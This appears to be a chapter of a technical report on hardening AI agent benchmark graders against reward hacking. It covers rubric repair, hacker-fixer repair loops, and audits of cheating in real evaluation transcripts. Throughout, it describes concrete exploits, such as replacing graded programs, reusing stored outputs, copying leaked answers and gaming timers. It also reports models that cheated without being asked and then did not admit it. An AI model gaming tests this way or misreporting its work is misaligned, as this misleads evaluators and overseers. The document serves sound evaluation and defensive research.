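Even database records can contain numbers that the agent typed in. Suppose an agent orders 100 panels and enters a price of 1 euro each, when the supplier charges 12. A grader that added up the agent's purchase orders would find a cost of 100 euros. A safer check takes only the supplier and the quantity from the order, looks up the price in the supplier's original offer, and gets 1,200 euros. It should use a copy of the offers saved before the run, in case the agent has edited the originals.

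Rana and Ivanov also flag any run that meets every constraint and appears to beat the proven optimum, since such a result would mean that either the mathematical model or the grader is wrong. None of the 16,159 runs by real models triggered this warning. The check would miss an agent that falsified its costs just enough to match the optimum.

*Exact-set matching* makes tasks that ask for a list harder to exploit. The grader compares the agent's whole list with the correct one and rejects it if any items are missing or extra. In the invoice task, an agent that knew there were three duplicates among 20 invoices would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of guessing the right set. Correct work can still fail if the instruction is vague. When an invoice appears twice, an agent might reasonably name the later copy or both copies, so the instruction has to specify which. The grader should also ignore harmless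 differences in order and spacing.

Hidden inputs protect tasks in which the agent builds something reusable, such as a program that finds duplicate invoices. The grader runs the program on folders that the agent has never seen. If a shortcut gives the right result on a fraction q of such folders, it passes all n with probability qⁿ, which is less than 1% for q = 0.5 and n = 7. The hidden folders must follow the rules in the instruction. If the instruction never mentioned credit notes, a correct program could fail on a folder that contains one, much as the hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro rejected correct fixes.

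Checks for forbidden side effects compare the environment before and after the run. Rana and Ivanov, for example, check that the agent has left unrelated business records untouched. A null agent always passes such a check, so designers should use the check to remove credit for damage rather than to award points for leaving things alone. Software also changes some records by itself, such as the time of the last login. Designers can find these changes by replaying the reference solution and then add them to a list of permitted differences.

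### Which omissions let bad answers win

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 apparent exploits while training models on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. A model wrote several answers to each task, and a judge without the rubric ranked them. A case counted as an apparent exploit when the answer with the highest rubric score lost this comparison to an answer that had scored at least 0.15 lower. GPT-5.5 then sorted the cases by cause:

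| Cause | Share | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for an error | 33% | a business report treats the whole market as the firm's own revenue | check the whole answer for errors |
| Ambiguous wording | 29% | two equivalent medical notes score 1.00 and 0.68 because one uses a synonym | ask for a specific statement and accept equivalents |
| No fault in the ranking | 17% | the supposed exploit does a tax calculation correctly, and the preferred answer uses a wrong threshold | leave the rubric alone |
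| Wrong expected answer | 14% | the rubric uses an outdated tax rate | verify the expected answer independently |
| Invented evidence | 6% | made-up studies score 0.69, and an honest answer that none exist scores 0.14 | check the sources, and give credit for saying that there are none |
| Missing required content | 1% | an answer recites background facts and omits the decision | add a criterion for the decision |

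Missing requirements account for only 1% of the cases, because models mostly exploited these rubrics by adding material. A designer who responds to every exploit by requiring more content is therefore likely to miss the main problem. The two largest causes are hard to distinguish, however. In about two thirds of the cases with either cause, GPT-5.5 named the other as its second choice.

The causes also depend on the subject. Invented evidence accounted for 10% of the medical cases and 2% of the legal and financial ones. Wrong expected answers accounted for 32% of the cases from a set of reports in science, finance and consulting.

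In the 17% of cases with no fault, the high-scoring answer was at least as good as the preferred one, or both failed in the same way. The judge without the rubric tended to prefer longer or tidier answers, and it couldn't verify laws or arithmetic. On legal and financial tasks, these false alarms rose from 19% of cases in the first half of training to 30% in the second. Before changing a criterion or a weight, designers should confirm that the supposed exploit is worse. Otherwise the change may cause the rubric to fail correct work.

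### Faults that no weighting can repair

The margin condition assumes that the agent can't tamper with the verdicts. If it can write its own test results, it can mark every criterion as met, so F is 0 whatever the weights. Gates and groups don't help, because the agent can change those verdicts too. If the agent can copy the reference solution, it earns the same verdicts as the reference agent, and the margin is again 0.

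*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* turns its eight classes of design error into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions fall into seven categories:

- isolation of the agent from the grader
- handling of the agent's input
- robustness of the judge
- robustness of the scoring
- evaluation logic
- the agent's permissions
- adversarial trial runs before release

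Better criteria can help with the scoring and the evaluation logic. Questions about isolation, input and permissions concern the system that produces the verdicts, and designers have to settle them before the weights are meaningful.

The most important safeguard is to grade outside the agent's environment, on a clean machine that receives only the required outputs and has fresh copies of the tests. The grader should treat those outputs as data and never run them with access to the scores or the expected answers. Isolation can also fail correct work, for instance when a program needs a package that the agent installed on its own machine. Replaying the reference solution through the complete process exposes some of these failures. Isolation does not fix weak criteria, as the later attacks on KernelBench showed.

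### Repairing the invoice rubric

The invoice rubric gave the reference agent 80 points, the null agent 20 and the adversarial agent 100. Three changes correct this ranking without altering any weights.

First, the report must name exactly the three duplicates. The adversarial agent's list of all 20 invoices then fails.

Second, the criteria for unchanged invoices and a clear report count only if the agent identifies the correct set of duplicates. The null agent therefore gets no points for leaving the folder alone, and an agent that reports the wrong duplicates gets none for presenting them clearly.

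Third, the designers correct the clarity check. Suppose their tests showed that the judge gave longer reports higher scores. The designers now ask the judge whether the manager could tell from the report which invoices are duplicates, and require it to quote the relevant lines. The reference agent's short list passes this new check.

| Criterion | Weight | Reference | Null | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
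| A report exists | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The report names exactly the three duplicates | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| No valid invoice has changed (only if the set is right) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The report is clear (only if the set is right) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The manager has been told | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **0** | **20** |

The adversarial agent now loses 80 points and the reference agent loses none, so the margin is 0.8. An agent can still earn the remaining 20 points by producing a file and a message, whatever they contain. The designers could make these points depend on the right set too, but then a careful agent that missed one duplicate would score zero.

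An agent that names two of the three duplicates and nothing else still gets only 20 points, the same as the adversarial agent. To separate them, the designers could score the 40-point criterion with F₁ and keep the exact match as the condition for the other two criteria. The first agent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F₁ is 0.8 and its total is 52. The adversarial agent has a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, so its F₁ is 0.26 and its total is about 30. The margin falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but partly correct work now outscores the exploit.

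Another agent might name the right duplicates, write a clear report and then delete all the valid invoices. It would lose only the 20 points for unchanged invoices and score 80. If the company can't accept such damage, the designers should multiply the whole score by the verdict on that criterion. The scores of the three test agents would stay the same, and the destructive agent would get zero.

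## Repairing a rubric and testing the repair

The changes to the invoice rubric stopped one adversarial agent, but a repair can leave another exploit in place. Suppose the file name of every duplicate ends in "copy". An agent could then name the right three invoices without comparing any of them and get full marks under the repaired rubric. A repair can also make a grader reject correct work. If the new check compares invoice numbers character by character, it will fail an agent that writes "No. 42" instead of "42".

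### Why one patch is rarely enough

Many tasks have several independent exploits. In one task that Zhong and colleagues audited, an agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. The grader relied on the names of installed packages, the description of a running process, and the output of a program that the agent could replace. Attackers used each weakness separately, so patching any one would have left the other two exploitable.

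A patch can also be too narrow. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a repair process that adds a test for each confirmed exploit, which the reference solution must pass and the exploit must fail. The paper also examines version 2 of SWE-bench Pro, released after 404 hours of repair work. Of 100 sampled tasks, 23 still had an exploit, although only language models, not people, judged the passing solutions wrong. One task called for a program that rewrites database queries, but the solution was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. If the designers added a 17th query, a table with 17 entries would pass. Generating new queries for every grading would address the cause.

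### The hacker–fixer loop

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues described an automated way to repair graders and test each repair. It uses three agents: a hacker, which is an adversarial agent; a fixer, which edits the grader; and a solver, which does the task honestly. For each task, the loop works as follows:

1. **Precheck.** The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the task is left out, because the solver could not show whether a later patch had broken it.
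2. **Attack.** The hacker makes up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. After a failure, it receives a summary of what went wrong.
3. **Patch.** The fixer reads the successful exploit and the grader's code, then changes the grader or the environment. It can't edit the instruction or the reference solution. If it thinks the hacker solved the task honestly, it can say so and leave the grader alone.
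4. **Validation.** The solver tries the patched task once.
5. **Commit or revert.** If the solver passes, the patch stays and the next attack targets the new version. Otherwise the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of the solver's failure.
6. **Stop.** The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, when the fixer accepts three exploits in a row as honest work, or after ten rounds.

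The hacker can read the grader's code in the first eight rounds, so it can look for exploits that an attacker without the code would probably miss. The last two rounds withhold the code to test the grader under normal conditions.

A single validation attempt can reject a good repair or accept a bad one. Suppose the solver passes an unchanged task 80% of the time. It will still fail 20% of the time after a harmless patch, so the loop will discard a good repair 20% of the time. A patch that wrongly rejects a quarter of correct solutions will still pass validation 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75). Small errors can also accumulate. If ten accepted patches each reject a different 2% of correct solutions, together they reject 20%.

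The stopping rule can also end the search too early. In one KernelBench experiment, the hacker could not read the grader and fixes were not shared across tasks. The loop stopped after two rounds and marked the grader as robust, but 52% of attacks based on known exploits still worked. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the hacker, succeeded in 61% of its own attacks, the same rate as before any repair.

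### How tasks share fixes

When many tasks use the same grading program, separate fixers would each have to discover the same repairs. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep a shared collection of fixes. A fixer can add a repair if it applies to the common grading program and contains nothing specific to the fixer's own task. When new fixes appear, each of the other tasks skips an attack round while the fixes are adapted to its grader and the result is validated. No task can skip two attack rounds in a row, so the search for exploits continues in every task.

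On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 changes to the collection. The final grader for task 001, which asks for a fast program to multiply square matrices, contains 15 of these changes, all of which came from work on 13 other tasks. One change runs the reference program and the submission in separate processes, and another makes the random test inputs unpredictable.

### How a patched grader blocked honest programs

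Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 first-level tasks for about 24 hours, leaving out any that needed too much memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer. They then chose task 001 as representative of the rest and tested its grader against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks using known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. For attacks that the stronger models had to devise themselves, the rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini and from 61% to 0% for Opus. Each model made only 49 new attacks, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

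These figures come from a grader that needed another repair after the loop had finished. To save time, the researchers validated patches on KernelBench by replaying the reference solution instead of having a model solve the tasks. The task instructions show a standard way to load custom code for graphics chips, but the reference solution doesn't use it. The fixer's patches blocked this method along with some exploits, and the loop accepted them because the reference solution still passed.

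The researchers then showed the fixer an honest program that the final grader rejected, and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two defences, and the researchers made the same changes to the graders from earlier rounds. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as percentages of attempts that passed:

| Grader | Known exploits | New attacks | Honest solutions |
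|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 76 | 98 |
| Round 5, before relaxing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 5, after relaxing | 41 | 61 | 98 |
| Final round, before relaxing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final round, after relaxing | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The round 5 grader appeared almost secure mainly because it rejected everything. Once honest programs could pass, most of the new attacks passed too. By the final round, the other defences could by themselves stop the attacks. An attack success rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the pass rate for honest work.

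In round 11, a fixer that was importing shared fixes temporarily corrected the mistake. It wrote a test program that used the standard route, saw it fail, and narrowed the first defence. Gemini's honest solutions then passed 94% of the time, but Opus's passed only 22% of the time, because Opus usually wrote its programs in a style that the other faulty defence blocked. Two rounds later, sharing between tasks had brought back the broad version of the first defence, and the pass rate returned to zero for both models.

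A model solver would probably have used the standard route and exposed the fault in the round that introduced it. But a single solver may always choose the same approach, as the difference between Gemini and Opus suggests. Designers should test patches on honest solutions from several models, save any solution that a patch wrongly rejects, and check that every later version accepts it.

### Why Terminal-Bench was harder to repair

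On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the solver too. Of the 100 tasks they started with, 77 passed the precheck. Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked each task eleven times, once with each of eight known exploits and three times without a hint. It also made three honest attempts at each task:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with known exploits that pass | 50% | 39% |
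| New attacks that pass | 39% | 17% |
| Tasks where at least one new attack passes | 56% | 30% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 76% | 65% |

When the researchers counted only attacks that a judge confirmed as exploits, the success rate of new attacks fell from 32% to 13%.

The repairs were less effective on Terminal-Bench than on KernelBench, partly because each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests and shares only the surrounding infrastructure, so most weak checks need separate repairs. KernelBench's tasks share one grading program, which allowed 100 searches to contribute to the same repair.

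The known exploits were also harder to stop. All eight came from human researchers and tampered with programs the grader relied on, which was possible because the agent and grader shared a machine. The most successful still worked 73% of the time after the repairs, down from 87%. Patches can make such tampering harder, but they run on a machine the agent may already have changed.

Some patches may have helped the attackers. When the hacker couldn't read the grader but tasks shared fixes, the success rate of confirmed attacks with known exploits rose from 43% to 51%. The hacker in that experiment never tried this kind of attack, so the fixer had no reason to prevent it. The researchers think the patches added programs that an attacker could tamper with.

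A few tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but a grader inside the same environment can't distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion. The designers would have to record the agent's actions from outside the environment or replace the task.

A model solver didn't prevent the 11-point fall in honest passes. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with the reference's. The test stopped agents that only claimed the program had finished fitting, but it also rejected solutions that used a slightly different but legitimate formula. The solver's attempt won't reveal this problem if it happens to use the reference's formula.

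### Patching ten benchmarks and attacking them again

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* tested repairs both by rerunning the original exploits and by searching for new ones. A coding agent first patched each of the ten benchmarks that BenchJack had audited. The original exploits then stopped working almost everywhere, which could have persuaded designers that the repairs had succeeded. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks.

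| Benchmark | Tasks exploited after the patches | Weakness that remained |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 99% | the original competition data still revealed the test answers |
| Terminal-Bench | 95% | the agent could replace a program that the grader ran |
| SkillsBench | 90% | a clean-up removed suspicious files only if they were small |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | a list of forbidden files covered only certain names |
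| NetArena | 69% | the agent's code still ran inside the grader's process |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | a clean-up covered only the top folder |
| OSWorld | 8% | a rule required three actions before the agent could call a task impossible, but pauses counted as actions |
| WebArena | 6% | the grader still accepted a short answer inside a long list |

Repairs were most likely to last when the grader read evidence from a process, user account or machine outside the agent's control. SWE-bench Pro, for example, limited where the agent's code could write, closed its network connection, and moved part of the grading to another machine. Its remaining exploits affected only projects written in Python. Replacing code that ran the agent's text as a program with code that only read it as data also tended to work. Lists of forbidden names and sizes failed because an attacker could choose another name or a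 larger file.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching and renewed attacks, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were exploitable, and BenchJack found no exploits in WebArena or OSWorld.

BenchJack's loop has an attacker and a defender but no solver, so false fails could go unnoticed even when the exploit rate is low. One patch to MLE-bench changed the condition for a gold medal from reaching a threshold to exceeding it. In one competition, the threshold is the perfect score of 1.0, so even a flawless honest submission can no longer win gold. BenchJack counts this patch among those that worked because it stopped the exploit on that task.

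### Repairs by weaker models

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a revised loop that starts by isolating the grader, as in their attack tests. The loop runs the reference solution to determine which files to transfer to the grading machine. The fixer can later change the list of permitted files as well as the grader, because the list may be so broad that it lets through programs the agent has altered, or so narrow that it leaves out files that correct solutions need.

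They also replaced the single validation attempt with three checks:

1. A model reviews the patch and rejects it if it removes or weakens a substantive test or changes what counts as completing the task.
2. The grader must accept every solution in a collection of known correct ones, including the reference solution where it is usable.
3. A solver that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution must pass.

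Each new correct solution goes into the collection, so later patches must accept it too. The hacker can read the grader throughout, and the loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

The question was whether today's weaker models could prepare graders for stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 155 from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra repaired 53 tasks from KernelBench. Three stronger models then attacked each task. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts:

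| Benchmark and attempt | Original | Separate grading | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, blind attacks | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks with source | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| KernelBench, blind attacks | 93.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| KernelBench, attacks with source | 98.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
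| SETA, blind attacks | 90.1 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| SETA, attacks with source | 98.9 | 95.1 | 74.2 |
| SETA, honest attempts | 95.3 | 96.3 | 90.3 |

The repairs therefore helped against a stronger attacker, and they lowered honest pass rates less than in the earlier Terminal-Bench experiment. The largest drop was on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

The researchers also tested the grader without its validation checks. Removing all of them lowered Opus's honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench from 91.2% to 71.2%. Attacks with the source also succeeded less often, at 57.5% instead of 63.1%, so a designer who measured only attacks would have preferred the worse grader. Removing only the collection of known solutions lowered the honest pass rate to 87.6%, while removing only the fresh solver hardly changed it.

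The fresh solver still caught at least one bad patch that the other checks missed. In a task to build an image classifier, a patched grader accepted all 11 known solutions. The solver then wrote a correct program that needed a file missing from the new list of permitted files. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file without removing the new defences.

Repeated repair also worked better than one large repair. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and patched them all at once. With validation, Opus still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks with the source after this single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. But the full loop used about six times as much computation, which may explain some of the difference.

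One KernelBench task shows why later rounds can find exploits that a single repair would miss. The task is to write a faster program for calculating averages. After the fixer had protected the reference's results and code, the hacker noticed that the grader checked results only before it started timing. The fixer made the grader check every timed run, but these runs all used the same input, so the hacker's program could reuse one stored result. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run. Three attacks then failed, and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found that the timer covered only work on the graphics chip, so a program could appear faster by doing its calculations elsewhere.

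After all the repairs, attackers with the source still succeeded in 40 to 81% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The weaker model could both solve and exploit every Terminal-Bench task used, so the results may not apply to tasks beyond its ability. The cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Zeng and colleagues estimate it at $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the calls to judges and reviewers.

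### A release sequence

Designers can combine these methods into a sequence and repeat it after every change to the task, the grader, the judge model or the weights. A small change can alter the ranking of the three test agents, as the harmless-looking rewording of the flight criterion did.

1. **Fix the version.** Give one version number to the instruction, environment, grader, judge model, judge prompt, weights and scoring rule together.
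2. **Run the reference agent.** Replay the reference solution several times, along with every other correct solution in the collection. Check each criterion as well as the total.
3. **Run the null agent.** Test it on every task, together with the trivial baselines that suit the task. Compare the scores with the limits set in advance.
4. **Run the adversarial agents.** Start with every saved exploit, then let a capable model search for new ones, both with and without the grader's source.
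5. **Repair the cause.** Save each confirmed exploit as a permanent test. After the repair, assign a new version number and return to step 2.
6. **Collect new honest attempts.** Ask at least two models that have seen neither the grader nor the reference solution to do the task. If the pass rate falls, have a person inspect the newly rejected work.
7. **Publish the results.** Report the three test agents' scores, the honest pass rate, and the number and type of failed attacks.

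Returning to step 2 is reasonable even after a small patch because most of the work is automatic. The patches that blocked honest KernelBench programs would have failed at step 6, and those programs would then have been in the collection for every later version.

### Rescoring old results

A model's old score and another model's new score aren't comparable if the rubric changed between them. What designers have to do about the old results depends on the change:

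| Change | What the old results require |
|---|---|
| Weights or scoring rule | recalculate the totals from the saved verdicts |
| Judge model or judge prompt | regrade the saved work of every model |
| Grading program | regrade saved outputs, or replay recorded actions in a clean environment |
| Instruction, tools or environment | run the models again |

Designers therefore need to save more than scores. Chen could correct his τ-bench results only because he had recorded the agents' actions. If a new grader needs a file that the designers didn't save from the old runs, they have to run the models again.

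Regrading saved work also assumes that the agent would have produced the same work under the new grader. Zhong and colleagues made this assumption when they tested every version of the KernelBench grader on the same submissions. It was reasonable because the attackers never saw the grader or learned whether they had passed. The assumption would not hold for an agent that can run the tests and revise its work, or for a model in training, which learns from its scores.

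Designers should rescore every model, including those whose results looked plausible, and publish the version number with each score. They should also inspect a sample of runs whose verdict changed. For example, the same Gemini 3.1 Pro model passed fewer honest attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks. Designers can find out how many of the rejected solutions were correct only by examining them.

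## How well the checks predict what real models do

An adversarial agent is told to cheat, so its success shows that an agent could raise its score by cheating, but not that cheating has raised any published score. BenchJack, for example, passed nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified without fixing a bug, but developers who report scores on that benchmark ask their models to fix the bugs. If models rarely cheat unless told to, published scores could be nearly right even when the grader is weak.

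Testing this objection requires ordinary runs, in which nobody asked the model to cheat. Evaluators usually save a transcript of each run, with the model's messages, its commands and their results. Several groups have searched large collections of transcripts for unearned credit.

### A US government review of old transcripts

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched transcripts of evaluations it had run for other purposes. There were too many for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewer cites the relevant messages and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI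 reported findings with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case where cheating appeared to have succeeded.

| Benchmark | Models and runs | Leaked solutions | Gamed graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | 11 models, varying numbers of runs | GPT-5 three times and o3 once, from solutions published online | none reported |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | 5 models, one run per task | o3 twice, from a newer version of the code | o4-mini on five tasks, with code that passed the tests but did not properly fix the bug |
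| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks on known software weaknesses | several models, varying numbers of runs | none reported | at least five models caused the required effect without using the specified weakness |

The seven cases of cheating on SWE-bench Verified came from 2,490 runs, a rate of 0.3%. Five were by o4-mini and raised its score by at most one percentage point. BenchJack's near-perfect score was therefore a poor predictor of how much these models gained from cheating. Cheating may have affected scores more on CVE-Bench, because several models found the same loopholes and each task makes up 7% of the benchmark.

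Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores its test files before grading. The low rate of successful cheating therefore depends partly on the grader's defences, and the same models might gain more from cheating on a benchmark without them.

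CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. The rate also looks higher among successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or overwritten tests.

### Shortcuts on a public leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total. They used language models to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

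AssistantBench asks agents to find information on the web. In eight cases, they found the benchmark's own answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

The most serious leak was in τ-bench's official software. One of its agent programs shows the model worked examples, which included tasks from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results. Searching the prompt for test material could have found the leak earlier.

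Transcripts also reveal faults that lower scores. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but under the agent program's instructions, they had to give an answer and mark separately that they had failed. Some models therefore submitted an explanation of why they couldn't answer, which the grader treated as an attempted answer. A scripted reference agent would not have exposed this conflict, because a script doesn't read instructions.

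It is harder to establish how much such faults changed the leaderboard. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) audited nine of its configurations. They assessed 27 channels through which solutions might reach an agent and could not confirm that any were closed. They confirmed incidents in four configurations. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on benchmark tasks than on matched controls, but the difference could have been due to chance. Even a leak that agents are known to have used may not have measurably raised the average score.

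### Benchmarks where unearned credit was common

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July 2026, examines 2,385 transcripts. For each one, a judge decides whether the benchmark had a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score then overstated the agent's ability.

On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, two models passed in 494 of 960 runs. The judge found the score misleading in 331 of those passes (67%). In most of these, the agent had found the paper the problem was based on and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the rest scored 0.403. Here, unlike in CAISI's results, ordinary behaviour made most passes unreliable evidence of scientific reasoning.

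The same study reports a similar figure for AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, but this figure, 24 of 36 tasks, counts every task that had a shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. In one task, the agent had to write a fast program to combine two tables, and the expected results were in a folder it could read. The agent ignored them and wrote the program. The AutoLab figure is therefore closer to an adversarial agent's list of weaknesses than to a rate of cheating.

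Five of the other benchmarks had no transcripts with misleading scores, and the rest had up to 21.7%. Even these figures are not all typical, because for five benchmarks the researchers had selected transcripts that already looked suspicious.

A score can also mislead when the agent exploits nothing. The WildClawBench benchmark's own check had marked the empty chapter summary as invalid, but the scoring program ignored this and gave the agent full marks.

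The objection about instructed cheating doesn't apply to this case, because an agent could trigger the fault without intending to cheat. A null agent would probably have exposed it before any model ran. CAISI's *Background* says of cheating in general that a score is invalid if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

### Three time horizons for one model

When cheating is common, the result can depend mainly on how evaluators count it. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) reported an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meant to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

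METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
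| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, passes four by cheating, and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 67% (4/6) if they discard the runs with cheating.

The rate without cheating could be anywhere from 40 to 80%, depending on how many of those four tasks the model could have solved honestly. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the other six, which is probably too generous if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Discarding cheated tasks also left METR with no data for several of the informative long ones.

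METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. Finding the cheating kept METR from publishing a badly inflated result but could not show what the model would have done without the loopholes.

### Cheating with and without permission

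Researchers could test the objection directly by running the same models on the same tasks, with and without an instruction to cheat. A search found no such study. The closest is *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which measured both kinds of run but on different sets of tasks.

In the first experiment, 17 models worked on 38 research tasks with ordinary instructions. The models cheated in 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks and 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific program. In the second experiment, 15 of the models had permission to cheat on 16 tasks, and 505 of 677 attempts (74.6%) passed by cheating.

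The difference doesn't isolate the effect of permission. In the second experiment, the researchers set the pass marks above the best honest results they had obtained, so the models also had less chance of passing honestly. Only six of the second experiment's tasks came from the first, and those had higher pass marks than before. The researchers say the second experiment doesn't estimate how often models cheat in practice.

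In the first experiment, differences between tasks explained much more of the variation than differences between models did. On one task, every model that ran it devised its own evaluation and graded itself. An adversarial agent may therefore be better at finding the tasks where models will cheat than at predicting how often they will cheat.

Ordinary cheating can also start late. In 51 transcripts where Huang and colleagues could identify the first sign of it, that sign appeared a median of 71% of the way through the run. An adversarial agent looks for exploits from the beginning, while a real model may turn to one only after trying to do the work, so short trial runs could end before it does.

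Other studies give very different rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested five models on hacking tasks without prompting them to cheat. All five tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately leaves shortcuts for agents to find in machine-learning tasks, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does the same for agents that use tools.

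| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | confirmed successful cheating, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Frontier Science | misleading scores, as a share of passing runs | 67% |
| AISI, GPT-5.4 | attempts, successful or not | 14.1% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | exploits where shortcuts are available, by model | 0 to 13.9% |
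| *BAITBENCH* | judges' verdicts that a final solution cheated, with planted shortcuts | 57.1% |

These rates can't be averaged into a general tendency to cheat, because they differ in what they count and in how easy cheating was. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers reporting such a rate state what unit they counted, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they did, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Instructions may reduce cheating only slightly. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt telling models to avoid strategies that would not generalise reduced the rate by about 6 points.

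### What transcripts reveal and what they leave out

Test agents can miss exploits that a later model finds. They are especially likely to miss leaks through the internet, because a reference script doesn't need to search for the answer and an attacker working offline can't.

Transcripts can also show that an agent reached a correct answer by a forbidden route. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. One agent wrote a program that worked from the supplied data. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks. The answers were right and the grader was isolated from the agent, so checking the answers more carefully or isolating the grader further would not have distinguished the two runs.

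Reviewers can overlook cheating even when the transcript contains it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* reports the judge's precision, the share of flagged runs that were real cases, and its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged. The actual number of cases is then roughly

actual cases ≈ flagged cases × precision / recall

On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled, the judge's precision was 0.94 and its recall was 0.76. If it flagged 100 runs in a larger set with the same error rates, 94 would be real cases, and it would have missed about 30 others. Hand checks of flagged transcripts, like those by CAISI and by Kapoor and colleagues, measure precision but not recall. To measure recall, people must also read some unflagged transcripts.

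Reviewers also cannot rely on the model's own account. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases where it did, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

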